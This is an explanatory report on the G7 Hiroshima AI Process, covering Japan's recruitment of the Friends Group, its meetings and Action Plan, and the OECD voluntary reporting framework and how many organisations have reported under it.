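# The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Japan's outreach on AI principles

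## What the G7 agreed and what Japan set out to do

The Hiroshima AI Process consists of voluntary international principles for artificial intelligence and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Group of Seven (G7) agreed both in 2023. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Japan held the G7's rotating annual presidency in 2023 and has since sought support for the documents outside the group. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries and regions that support the spirit of the process. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) reported having 66 members in March 2026. A separate reporting framework, through which organisations publish descriptions of how they follow the code, opened in February 2025 at the Organisation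 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the December framework

In 2016, seven years before the Hiroshima AI Process began, Japan argued for international guidelines on AI research and development at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu. The OECD then took up the question and published its AI Principles in 2019, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which now runs the Friends Group, recounts in *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024).

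Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, made the subject urgent. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025), a set of slides by two MIC officials, begins with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of GPT-4 in March 2023. G7 digital ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April 2023 and stressed interoperability, the degree to which work done to satisfy one set of AI rules also counts towards another. They also expected technical standards and similar tools to let people assess AI systems in comparable ways.

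Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima summit of 19–21 May, the leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" for discussing generative AI by the end of the year. The ministers were to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that runs practical AI projects. The leaders suggested topics including copyright, transparency and disinformation. The Hindu (2023) reported that a first meeting took place on 30 May and that the leaders had not said in the summit communiqué what the process should produce.

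On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on developers to commit to applying the code. They also instructed ministers to draw up a work plan and to consult governments, companies, academics and civil society outside the G7, "including developing and emerging economies".

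On 1 December the digital ministers met by video and endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which the leaders approved five days later. The framework has four parts:

- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, which served as an input to the other documents
- the guiding principles, now in two sets, one for developers and one for everybody who builds or uses AI
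- the code of conduct for developers
- cooperation on projects, such as a "Global Challenge" to test ideas against disinformation

The main addition in December was a set of principles for all AI actors. They repeat the eleven principles for developers, to be applied "when and as relevant and appropriate", since a hospital that buys an AI system, for example, cannot do everything the system's developer can. Under a twelfth principle, which concerns users more directly, people and organisations should improve their own and others' digital literacy and share information about emerging risks.

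### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions under the same headings as the principles for developers, with more detail under most of them. Three of the actions concern finding and reducing risk. Under action 1, developers should test systems before and after release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders, and should document the tests. One suggested method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The risks to look for include discrimination, disinformation, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under action 2, developers should watch for weaknesses and misuse after release, and might pay outsiders who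 find faults. Under action 5, they should adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, and train their staff in them.

Action 6 is devoted to security. Developers should protect their servers, their data and especially their model weights, the learned numerical values that make a model work and that a thief could use to run it. They should also restrict internal access to unreleased weights and run a programme to detect insider threats.

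Two of the actions concern disclosure. Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release (action 3), covering the evaluations they ran, what the system can and cannot do, its effects on safety and society, and the results of red-teaming. They should also share information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other developers, public authorities and the public, while protecting intellectual property (action 4). Under action 7, developers should provide ways of marking AI content, such as watermarks, so that users can recognise it. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user.

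Under the first three of the remaining four actions, developers should give priority to safety research (action 8) and to AI that helps with climate, health and education (action 9), and should contribute to international technical standards (action 10). Action 11 covers training data, personal data and copyright, and is among the most weakly worded. Organisations "are encouraged" to manage data quality and to respect privacy and intellectual property. The only firm statement is that they should comply with the law, which they were already required to do. The code is also weaker on transparency about training datasets than the principles it elaborates. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, appropriate transparency "should also be supported", whereas in the code it is one of several measures that an organisation "could"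 take.

Similar qualifications appear throughout the text. Action 2 begins, "Identify and mitigate vulnerabilities, and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse, after deployment". An organisation must decide for itself which incidents it is appropriate to address, how quickly, and how much mitigation is enough. Two developers could respond quite differently to the same incident and both truthfully say they follow action 2.

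### What the code covers and how far it binds

The code applies to "advanced AI systems", which the G7 defined almost circularly as the most advanced AI systems, "including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks.) The G7 set no threshold of computing power, capability or number of users, so a developer has to judge whether its system falls under the code. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may all endorse the code.

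The G7 called the code "voluntary guidance". No authority enforces it, and it sets no penalty for organisations that ignore it, or that endorse it and then break it. National law still applies. The G7 presented the code as something for organisations to follow while governments develop more lasting rules, and left each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way. It also promised to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable, which led to the later reporting framework.

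Some of the looseness was deliberate. In an article about the framework, the Government of Japan (2024) explained that the drafters kept it somewhat abstract so that parties with different perspectives could agree. The article quotes Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, who considered it an achievement to have included as much specific content as they did in seven months. This is a fair defence of the code as a diplomatic product but a weaker one of the code as a standard of behaviour. The article also overstates the code's force when it describes it as a list of actions that developers "must abide by".

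Outside opinion is similarly divided. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa regard the framework as a promising sign of international alignment. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group and one of the organisations supporting the Friends Group, welcomed the process as critical progress but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. On its page *Hiroshima AI Process*, CAIDP says it asked them to turn the principles into enforceable law.

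### The launch in Paris

In the first item of their December 2023 work plan, the ministers planned to approach partner governments and use international forums "to broaden support" for the principles and the code (G7, 2023). Japan had a suitable forum in May 2024, when it chaired the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in Paris, sixty years after joining the organisation.

On 2 May, at a side event on generative AI, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Friends Group "with the participation of 49 countries and regions". His main reason, given in the *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event* (2024), was that AI affects humanity at large, so many countries need a common understanding of how to develop and use it. Members would work together to implement the principles and the code, and to enable people all over the world to benefit from safe AI. Kishida also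 said the process had already "contributed to reducing specific risks related to generative AI", but the speech gives no example. At that date the G7 had no means of checking whether any developer was following the code, and the reporting framework came nine months later.

Other Japanese statements add further motives. In *Co-Creation of the Flow of Change*, the main address to the ministerial meeting that day, Kishida (2024) urged the OECD to reach out to non-member countries as a companion in their development "rather than imposing values", and offered Japan as a bridge to Asia. According to MIC's account of the meeting, Takeaki Matsumoto, then the minister in charge of MIC, called interoperability crucial if people around the world are to benefit from AI. Japan also has a commercial interest. *AI Diplomacy*, a more recent page from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as directly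 influencing national power and presents cooperation with the Global South, broadly the developing countries, alongside the aim of expanding Japan's AI business abroad.

Kishida did not name the 49 members in the speech, but the foreign ministry published the list in *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD)* (2024), its record of the event. It consists of the seven G7 countries, the European Union and 41 others. Thirty-six of the 49 were OECD members, whose governments already worked together on AI policy there. The non-members included India, Argentina, Singapore, Thailand, Laos and the United Arab Emirates. China, Brazil and all African countries were absent. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined by video and said he hoped for more participation from the Global South, which was underrepresented on the initial list.

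### What a government accepts by joining

The Friends Group does not regulate anything, although a news report of the launch carried by Newsday described an international framework for the "regulation and use" of generative AI. The word "use" is defensible.

Teramura and Iida write that member governments "are expected to support the spirit" of the principles and the code, and this is all a government accepts by joining. They say the group holds meetings, online or in person, where governments share information about AI, as well as workshops and conferences involving industry and academia. Joining is not accession to a treaty, and none of the terms they describe obliges a member to pass a law, adopt the code as national policy, pay a contribution, report on its own conduct or persuade its companies to report on theirs. A country with no advanced AI developer can join on the same terms as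 the United States. The code's actions are for organisations that develop AI, and apart from a reminder that states must respect international human rights law, it contains almost nothing for a government to carry out.

Australia's experience suggests that joining the Friends Group required little change. In *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the framework as a voluntary set of principles, consistent with the country's existing policy approach and with other global principles it already supported. The department announced no new measures and mentioned the chance for diverse Indo-Pacific voices to contribute as a benefit of joining.

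Low demands make recruitment easier, which may well have been the point. But they also make membership poor evidence of any further commitment. Kishida said that members would work to implement the principles and the code, which is much more than supporting their spirit, and nothing in the terms of membership would move a government from support to implementation.

### Four tests

Japan and the G7 stated their aims clearly enough that the effort can be tested against them. The easiest test is whether countries beyond the G7 join. In October 2023, the G7 leaders asked for outreach to developing and emerging economies, and MIC, in *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023) ("On the Hiroshima AI Process"), summarised the first item of the work plan as outreach to increase the number of supporting countries. It therefore matters both how many countries join and how many of them come from outside the OECD and its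 usual partners.

A harder test is whether members act on Kishida's promise of joint work to implement the documents. Evidence would include national guidelines that draw on the code, or programmes that help local developers apply it. Attending meetings satisfies the terms of membership but does not fulfil that promise.

The third test is whether organisations report. In December 2023 the ministers promised to propose monitoring tools that would help developers stay accountable. The reporting framework existed by March 2025, when MIC said in *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025) ("International trends including the Hiroshima AI Process") that one purpose of the Friends Group's first in-person meeting was to get AI developers in each country to take part, to make the code effective. That target is wider than a handful of large American and Japanese companies.

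Last, the reports have to be comparable, and people have to use them. The G7 ministers who met in Takasaki in April 2023 made comparable assessment of AI systems an aim before the process was named. In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier for users and other stakeholders to understand, according to CAIDP. A customer, regulator or researcher can use a report to hold a developer to account only if they can compare it with another developer's report, see a difference that matters, and act on it.

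## How countries were recruited and what they did after joining

### From 49 members to 66

Six more countries joined in 2024 after the launch in Paris: Kenya on 14 May, Brunei and Nigeria on 30 May, Israel on 9 June, Cambodia on 6 September and Viet Nam on 2 December. These dates come from MIC's *News & Updates* page, although Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026) puts the country's entry in May. The additions raised membership from 49 to 55, and it was still 55 when the group first met in person in February 2025.

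Only three more countries joined in the eight months after that meeting. Eight then joined between the end of October 2025 and mid-March 2026, in the run-up to the second in-person meeting. MIC explained in *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025) ("Report on international trends") that it wanted the second meeting to bring in more supporters, including from the Global South, so the timing is probably connected to the meeting.

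The table draws on MIC's own announcements and briefings, including *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) and *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026) ("Report on international and domestic trends").

| Date | Members | New since the previous row | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Launch | – |
| February 2025 | 55 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam | 16 |
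| October 2025 | 58 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt | 26 |
| November 2025 | 59 | Switzerland | 30 |
| February 2026 | 62 | Philippines, Senegal, Peru | 36 |
| March 2026 | 66 | Four more | 38 |

Later totals of 70 members in August 2026 and 52 partners in October 2026 would fit the trend but remain unconfirmed.

The Partners' Community more than doubled in just over a year. Its role is to help member governments understand and apply the Hiroshima documents, and to encourage AI developers to report. Partners take on no obligations, financial or otherwise. The 16 founders listed in MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025) were seven Japanese companies, five American companies, the European non-profit SaferAI, and three public bodies, namely the OECD, the World Bank and Japan's aid agency, JICA. Later arrivals made the community more varied, but only two of the 36 partners in February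 2026 were companies from developing countries, Infosys of India and Impact AI of South Africa.

Recruitment ran alongside Japan's regional diplomacy. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists an offer to Africa of training and help with AI governance, announced in August 2025, and an AI "co-creation" initiative with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), launched that October. Senegal and the Philippines joined the Friends Group within months, though the timing does not prove that the offers persuaded them.

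### Who is in and who is outside

The breakdown below covers the 61 countries that were members in February 2026, excluding the European Union as a body. It uses the income classes the World Bank set in July 2025.

| Region | Countries | High income | Upper-middle income | Lower-middle income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| East, South and Southeast Asia | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Americas | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
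| Africa | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Middle East | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Oceania | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 43 | 9 | 9 |

More than half the members are European, 70% are rich, and none is in the World Bank's low-income class. Most of this imbalance dates from the group's launch. Of the 13 countries that joined between May 2024 and February 2026, ten are middle-income and 11 are outside the OECD. The other two, Israel and Switzerland, were the last OECD members still missing. Japan therefore sought out developing and emerging economies, as the G7 leaders had asked, and had the most success in Southeast Asia, where nine of ASEAN's 11 countries are now members. Only four of Africa's more than fifty countries have joined.

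India has been a member from the start. In February 2026 the large countries outside the group included China, Brazil, Russia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. Brazil sent an observer to the March meeting. China is the most important non-member because many developers of advanced AI are based there.

China's government does not seem to object to the general language. In March 2024, China was one of 123 countries that co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the phrase Japan uses for the Hiroshima process. The resolution was also non-binding, and it had nearly twice as many sponsors as the Friends Group has members, probably because some governments find it harder to endorse a process designed by the G7 than one from the UN, whatever the text says.

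### Two meetings in Tokyo

The Friends Group meets online regularly and in person about once a year, according to *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026) ("Promoting international ICT strategy"), a chapter of MIC's annual white paper. About 40 countries and regions sent officials, typically at director-general level, to the first in-person meeting, held in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. Members presented their AI policies, heard from companies and international organisations, and visited the electronics company NEC and a national research institute, NICT. The group had 55 members at the time, according to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025), so about 73% attended.

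Of the 66 members, 34 (52%) attended the second meeting on 15 and 16 March 2026. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026) reports 190 participants, including representatives of 32 of the 38 partners. Nine countries took part at ministerial level: Japan, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Indonesia, Norway, Finland, Switzerland and Peru.

The number of countries attending thus fell while membership grew by 11. The 2025 figure is rounded, but rounding cannot explain the drop, since even 37 countries would have been two thirds of the members. Many governments evidently joined the group without sending anyone to Tokyo. They may still have been interested, since attendees seem to have been more senior than before, no government is known to have left, and some officials may have been reluctant to travel again a month after the global AI summit in India.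 MIC has also not said how many members join the online meetings, which matter more to governments with small travel budgets.

Thirty-two of the group's 66 countries and regions did not attend the March meeting. The minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, nevertheless wrote in the foreword to MIC's 2026 white paper that a call for cooperation at the meeting had won the agreement of the 66. The absent members may have agreed by other means, but their agreement cannot be inferred from the meeting.

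### The Action Plan 2026

The main product of the second meeting was the Action Plan 2026, a list of projects that members and partners intend to carry out voluntarily over the following year. The Friends Group sets out seven broad activities in the body of the plan and names who will lead each one. An annex has 20 entries in which governments and organisations describe their own contributions. These entries fall into three classes based on their main content.

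| Class | Entries | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| New or expanded projects | 6 | Singapore, Thailand, Asian Productivity Organization, Fayston Preparatory School, JICA, network of GPAI expert centres |
| Single events or publicity | 4 | Adobe, CAIDP, ISACA, SaferAI |
| Existing activities or general aims | 10 | Anthropic, Autodesk, Business Software Alliance, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NTT, Salesforce, UN Development Programme (UNDP) |

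Half the entries in the annex would therefore be much the same without the plan. Anthropic writes that it publishes safety evaluations and a policy for managing the risks of its models. Autodesk, which makes design software, mentions its 40 or more "AI transparency cards" and calls itself the world's leading publisher of original AI research on the geometry of computer-aided design. Some entries are hard to classify. UNDP promises to help more than 20 countries with AI readiness in 2026, which is substantial work, but describes this as part of its own programmes, with no role for the Friends Group. Moving UNDP to the first class would still leave nine entries in the last.

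Adobe proposes a seminar in the second half of 2026 on recording where digital content came from, and SaferAI proposes a workshop by the middle of that year on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI. ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security professionals, proposes a roundtable on training. CAIDP offers a web page, a webinar and coverage in its newsletter.

The new projects vary widely in ambition. Fayston, a school in South Korea, will compare the reporting framework with school governance and accreditation rules, and plans a working paper. JICA intends to expand an online AI course for the Global South that it first ran in 2025. The Asian Productivity Organization's programme includes podcasts, panels, a summit and internships. The GPAI centres in Canada, France and Japan will help set up student groups in developing countries. Most of this is education about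 AI in general and has little to do with the code of conduct.

Only two of the 20 entries come from governments other than Japan's. The body of the plan also lists Egypt, whose communications ministry is one of 13 co-leaders of a seminar series. That makes three of the 65 members besides Japan, and none belongs to the G7. Britain will co-host Thailand's workshop, but the other governments that wrote the code have otherwise left the leading roles to Japan, whose ministry co-leads five of the seven activities.

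### The work with Southeast Asia

Singapore offers to lead a project with MIC that may be the most useful one for the original aims. Officials plan to compare the code of conduct, item by item, with ASEAN's guide to AI governance. ASEAN published the guide in February 2024, and Singapore then led work on an expanded version that covers generative AI.

Yoichi Iida, who chairs the Friends Group, explains the reasoning in *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* (2025) ("The state of governance discussions in digital fields, including AI"). The code is for companies, while the ASEAN guide also includes recommendations to governments, so their structures differ, but their main content is similar. The expanded guide covers incident reporting, testing, security and the origin of content, which are all among the code's eleven actions. Developers began applying the code first, and Japan hopes that sharing their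 experience will help the two work together in practice.

If the comparison is precise enough, a company that has documented its testing under the code would know which parts of the ASEAN guide it has already satisfied. This interoperability would save companies effort, but comparing the two texts cannot show whether anyone follows either of them.

Thailand's project is a workshop with the OECD, Japan's foreign ministry and Britain, following a first one in August 2025. Participants will test a prototype of the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, which is meant to help emerging and developing economies turn the OECD AI Principles into national policy. Officials will also collect views from Southeast Asia. This gives countries outside the OECD some influence over the toolkit before it is finished.

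The World Bank's AI Academy has the widest planned reach. The bank and MIC plan to hold courses in Japan for Friends Group members on skills, infrastructure, small AI systems and applications in local languages. The plan does not include a start date, budget or number of places, and the annex does not list the academy.

Some of Japan's training is open to non-members. In the week of the March meeting, the foreign ministry brought AI policy officials to Japan from six Southeast Asian member countries and from Brazil, which is not a member. Including a possible recruit was sensible, but it makes it difficult to attribute what officials learn to the Friends Group.

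### What has followed since March

CAIDP has published the web page it promised, *Hiroshima AI Process*, which brings together the main documents, a timeline and membership figures. CAIDP was still updating it in May 2026. MIC has produced a guide for organisations preparing their first report, which it summarises in *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要* ("Overview of the guide to joining the reporting framework"). For each question in the questionnaire, the guide provides a Japanese translation, explains the purpose and describes common answers and good practice from earlier reports. It serves the plan's aim of helping organisations use the framework, although it is not one of the annexed projects.

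It is unconfirmed whether the ASEAN comparison, the second Thai workshop or the World Bank academy has gone ahead. The plan sets no date for any of them and nobody has to report on progress, so a lack of announcements would not show that the work had stopped. Only three of the 20 entries (those of Adobe, SaferAI and the Asian Productivity Organization) give a month or quarter for future work, which makes it hard to hold the other contributors to a schedule.

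Japan is the clearest case of a government putting the Hiroshima documents into practice. According to Iida, Japan's AI guidelines for business include a request that organisations dealing with advanced systems follow the Hiroshima principles. MIC and the economy ministry published the guidelines, which are also voluntary, in April 2024 and updated them in March 2026, partly to reflect international discussions such as the Hiroshima process. If the ASEAN comparison leads other governments to revise their guidance, that would be the first strong evidence that the joint implementation Kishida promised had spread beyond Japan.

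### The case for a loose group, and against it

Yuko Harayama, who heads the GPAI expert centre in Tokyo, told the 2025 meeting that the Friends Group differed from other international frameworks because participation was voluntary and carried no legal obligations. The World Economic Forum (2025), itself a partner, argues that this suits countries still building their AI institutions, because they can align with shared principles before they are ready to regulate.

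A binding treaty on AI has attracted fewer signatories than the Friends Group has members. The Council of Europe opened its treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, four months after the Friends Group began. By MIC's count, 16 countries and the EU had signed it by November 2025, when the Friends Group had 59 members. The comparison is imperfect because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states and the treaty came from a European body. Still, it seems unlikely that Laos, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates would all have joined a demanding agreement so quickly.

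Ayako Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised the Japanese government, argues instead in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* that repeated meetings, consultations and questionnaires have given participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices, which summit declarations rarely do. This is plausible, and such effects would take years to appear in law. But Takemi's evidence mostly shows that the activities took place. For example, 190 people came to Tokyo and spent three hours in breakout sessions. Examples of officials who changed a policy because of what they heard would be more persuasive.

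One objection is that members with no obligations may never do more than express support. CAIDP made a version of this argument when it called for enforceable law while joining the Partners' Community. The group's record also lends it some support, since nearly half the members stayed away in March and very few lead any of the work.

Members' stated goals have little to do with the code. Arab News reported that when the United Arab Emirates joined, as the only Arab member at the time, its AI minister spoke of innovation and collaboration. Singapore plans to use a session on AI agents to gather case studies for its own governance framework. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave one of the two ministerial keynotes at the March 2026 meeting, but MIC's account of the meeting does not include what Malaysia asked for.

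Cambodia's minister, Chea Vandeth, gave the other keynote. According to his ministry, he spoke about Cambodia's experience with AI and the need to cooperate on shared challenges, and endorsed general principles such as transparency and fairness. In a separate meeting, he and Hayashi discussed digital infrastructure, cybersecurity, training and AI, and reviewed progress under a memorandum their countries had signed in January. The ministry's account does not mention the code of conduct or the reporting framework.

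Japan's offer matches these wishes. In a message to the same meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised work on AI that reflects each country's languages and culture, along with training, joint research and help with social problems (*The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026). For a country with few AI developers, this help is probably more useful than a code written for companies based elsewhere. It also gives the government a reason to stay in the group even if no company there ever files a report.

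## How an organisation reports, and how many have

### From the G7's request to a questionnaire

The monitoring tools that G7 ministers promised in December 2023 took just over a year to build. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 committed in the Trento Declaration to developing a way to monitor how organisations apply the code of conduct. It then asked the OECD to design one.

The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from businesses, academics and civil society groups. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations in 10 countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions and AI auditing firms. Half the countries (Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland) were outside the G7, while Italy and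 France had no participants. The G7 agreed on the questions and the basic rules at the end of 2024, and the OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

### Filing a report

The OECD accepts reports only from organisations in jurisdictions that meet its conditions. Organisations of any size may take part, including companies that use AI but do not develop it. To report, an organisation answers every question on an online form and attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge at the time.

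The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, which MIC reproduces in its guide for new participants. Version 2.0 replaced it in May 2026, keeping the sections but changing some of the questions.

| Section | Questions in version 1 | What an organisation describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it classifies risks, tests systems before release, and uses outside experts and incident reports |
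| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | How it acts on test results, limits bias, protects privacy and copyright, and secures model weights |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about capabilities, limits, test results and sources of training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | Who oversees AI risk, how it trains staff, and how it records and shares incidents |
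| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | How people can tell that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output |
| 6. Research and investment | 4 | Its work on safety, content authentication, and social and environmental risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | Its projects with wider benefits, support for digital literacy, and work with civil society |

Some of the questions are several questions in one, so answering them takes more work than their number would lead one to expect. One item on information security has five parts, covering cybersecurity policy, the protection of model weights, the handling of vulnerabilities, the frequency of security reviews and the detection of insider threats. Most items ask how the organisation does something, so the natural way to answer is to describe a process. The questions in the third section are more concrete, such as whether an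 organisation's public documents include red-teaming results.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD Secretariat (its staff) then checks that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions, and that links and other supporting materials are accessible. The Secretariat does not assess the substance of the answers, so a company could pass all three checks while describing a rigorous programme of safety testing that it had never carried out. The OECD may also request supporting information that it would not publish, but it is unclear how it would use this information, since it does not assess substance.

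The OECD publishes each report in full under the reporting organisation's name. It warns above the list of reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" their content before publication, so the reporting organisation must leave out anything confidential.

Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire also appear under the "HAIP Brand" (for Hiroshima AI Process), with their names and logos on the OECD's website. The OECD says that listing them does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the code. It may remove an organisation that turns out to be ineligible, goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for further information, or is found to have given inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Only the last of these grounds concerns conduct, and the rules set out no procedure for discovering such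 cases.

The yearly renewal rule is also less strict than it looks. According to the pilot page, organisations "must" complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months, but when the OECD launched version 2.0 it only invited them to update their reports annually. Nine organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, had not filed again by late November 2026. Their reports, all now more than a year old, are still on the public list.

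### What version 2.0 changed

The framework's questions were standardised, but the answers were hardly comparable because nearly all of them were free text. When the framework opened, a law firm's blog post, Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), said that companies could present their efforts in a standardised and comparable way. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the length of each report, including 10 pages for ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, 18 for Hitachi and 23 for Amazon. To find out how many companies used outside testers, a reader had to read every report and decide what counted as an outside tester.

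The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now have both tick boxes and space for a description. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that this lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

The change shows in how an organisation describes its own role. In version 1, every organisation answered the same questions, many of which were written as if the respondent had developed a model. One began, "Describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)", and respondents were then asked how the tests showed that a model or system was ready to leave the development stage. A company that had built a customer service tool on someone else's model had to work out how much of this applied to it, and readers had to infer the company's role from its answers.

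The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has each organisation tick a box to show its role. It separates model developers from application developers, which build AI models into products or services for others to deploy, and from deployers, which put AI systems into use and typically control their day-to-day operation. Each kind of organisation can then concentrate on the questions most relevant to its role. An optional question covers size, starting with micro enterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. Readers who want to compare small deployers no longer have to identify them first.

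Version 2.0 also includes direct questions about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with limited supervision. The version 1 questions on risk did not mention agents, so a company that left them out of its answer might have had none or might not have thought to discuss them. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the first 31 organisations to use version 2.0 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks.

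Another addition is a link to the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. An organisation can refer to a tool it already uses or add a new one for others to look up.

Small firms probably gain the most from these changes. Version 1 required dozens of written answers, and MIC's guide to writing them is about 70 pages long. Now a company without a compliance department can quickly tick a box, and it can see from the options what other organisations do. Canada's government had already looked at the difficulties small firms face during its G7 presidency in 2025. Its toolkit for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI identified three actions in the code as especially hard for them: assessing risks before deployment, monitoring for incidents afterwards, and contributing to technical standards.

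Companies that already comply with European law may save effort too. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions show strong or partial alignment. That is a little under half of all the questions, so companies would still have plenty to write.

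The tick-box questions in Version 2.0 may lead to less detailed reports. Version 1 already contained at least one yes-or-no question, on whether organisations use incident reports, including those of other organisations, to identify risks. MIC found that many had answered yes, and its guide offers almost no further advice on the question because there is nothing more to write. Readers cannot tell from these answers which incidents a company studied or whether it changed anything as a result. Version 2.0 keeps space for such explanations, so the level of detail will depend on how much organisations choose to write after ticking the box.

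The new form also makes it harder to compare a company's reports over time. Sixteen organisations appear to have reported under both versions by October 2026. Some questions and most answer formats differ between the two, so a change in a company's answers may reflect the new form rather than a change in what it does.

### Who has reported

The table gives the number of reports published under each version, based on the OECD's list and MIC's guide.

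| Date | Version | Reports | From Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1 | 19 | 7 |
| June 2025 | 1 | 20 | 7 |
| End of December 2025 | 1 | 25 | 9 |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.0 | 31 | 7 |
| 19 November 2026 | 2.0 | 35 | 8 |

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the first 19 organisations to report, including Google, Microsoft and Fayston, a South Korean school. Only one more had reported by June 2025, and another five by the end of the year, the last of them Infosys. No others reported until version 2.0 opened.

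About 40 different organisations have reported since the framework began, or 44 with the four that reported in November. Only 15 of the 31 were new in October, so adding the 25 reports to the 31 would count many organisations twice.

The total also means something different than it did in 2025. Although the code is for developers of advanced AI, the new reporters include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. Its report may be useful to other transport companies, but it is little evidence of whether the companies building the most advanced models follow the code.

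OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere are among the 31 reporting organisations. Google reported under version 1 and appears to have reported again, though this is unconfirmed. Amazon has so far reported only under version 1, and Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, has pledged a report but not yet published one. Meta and xAI have not reported under either version, nor has any Chinese developer. The framework therefore covers many of the leading developers, but the gaps include major developers of models that anyone can download and adapt.

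Japan's share of the reports has fallen, from seven of 19 in April 2025 to seven of 31 in October 2026. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* ("G7 digital ministers issue chair's statement on frontier AI safety"), concludes that organisations abroad accounted for all the growth and that Japan still has to bring in more of its own developers. Among the Japanese companies, SoftBank and Preferred Networks have dropped out since the first round, at least for now, while Hitachi and the health technology company Ubie have joined.

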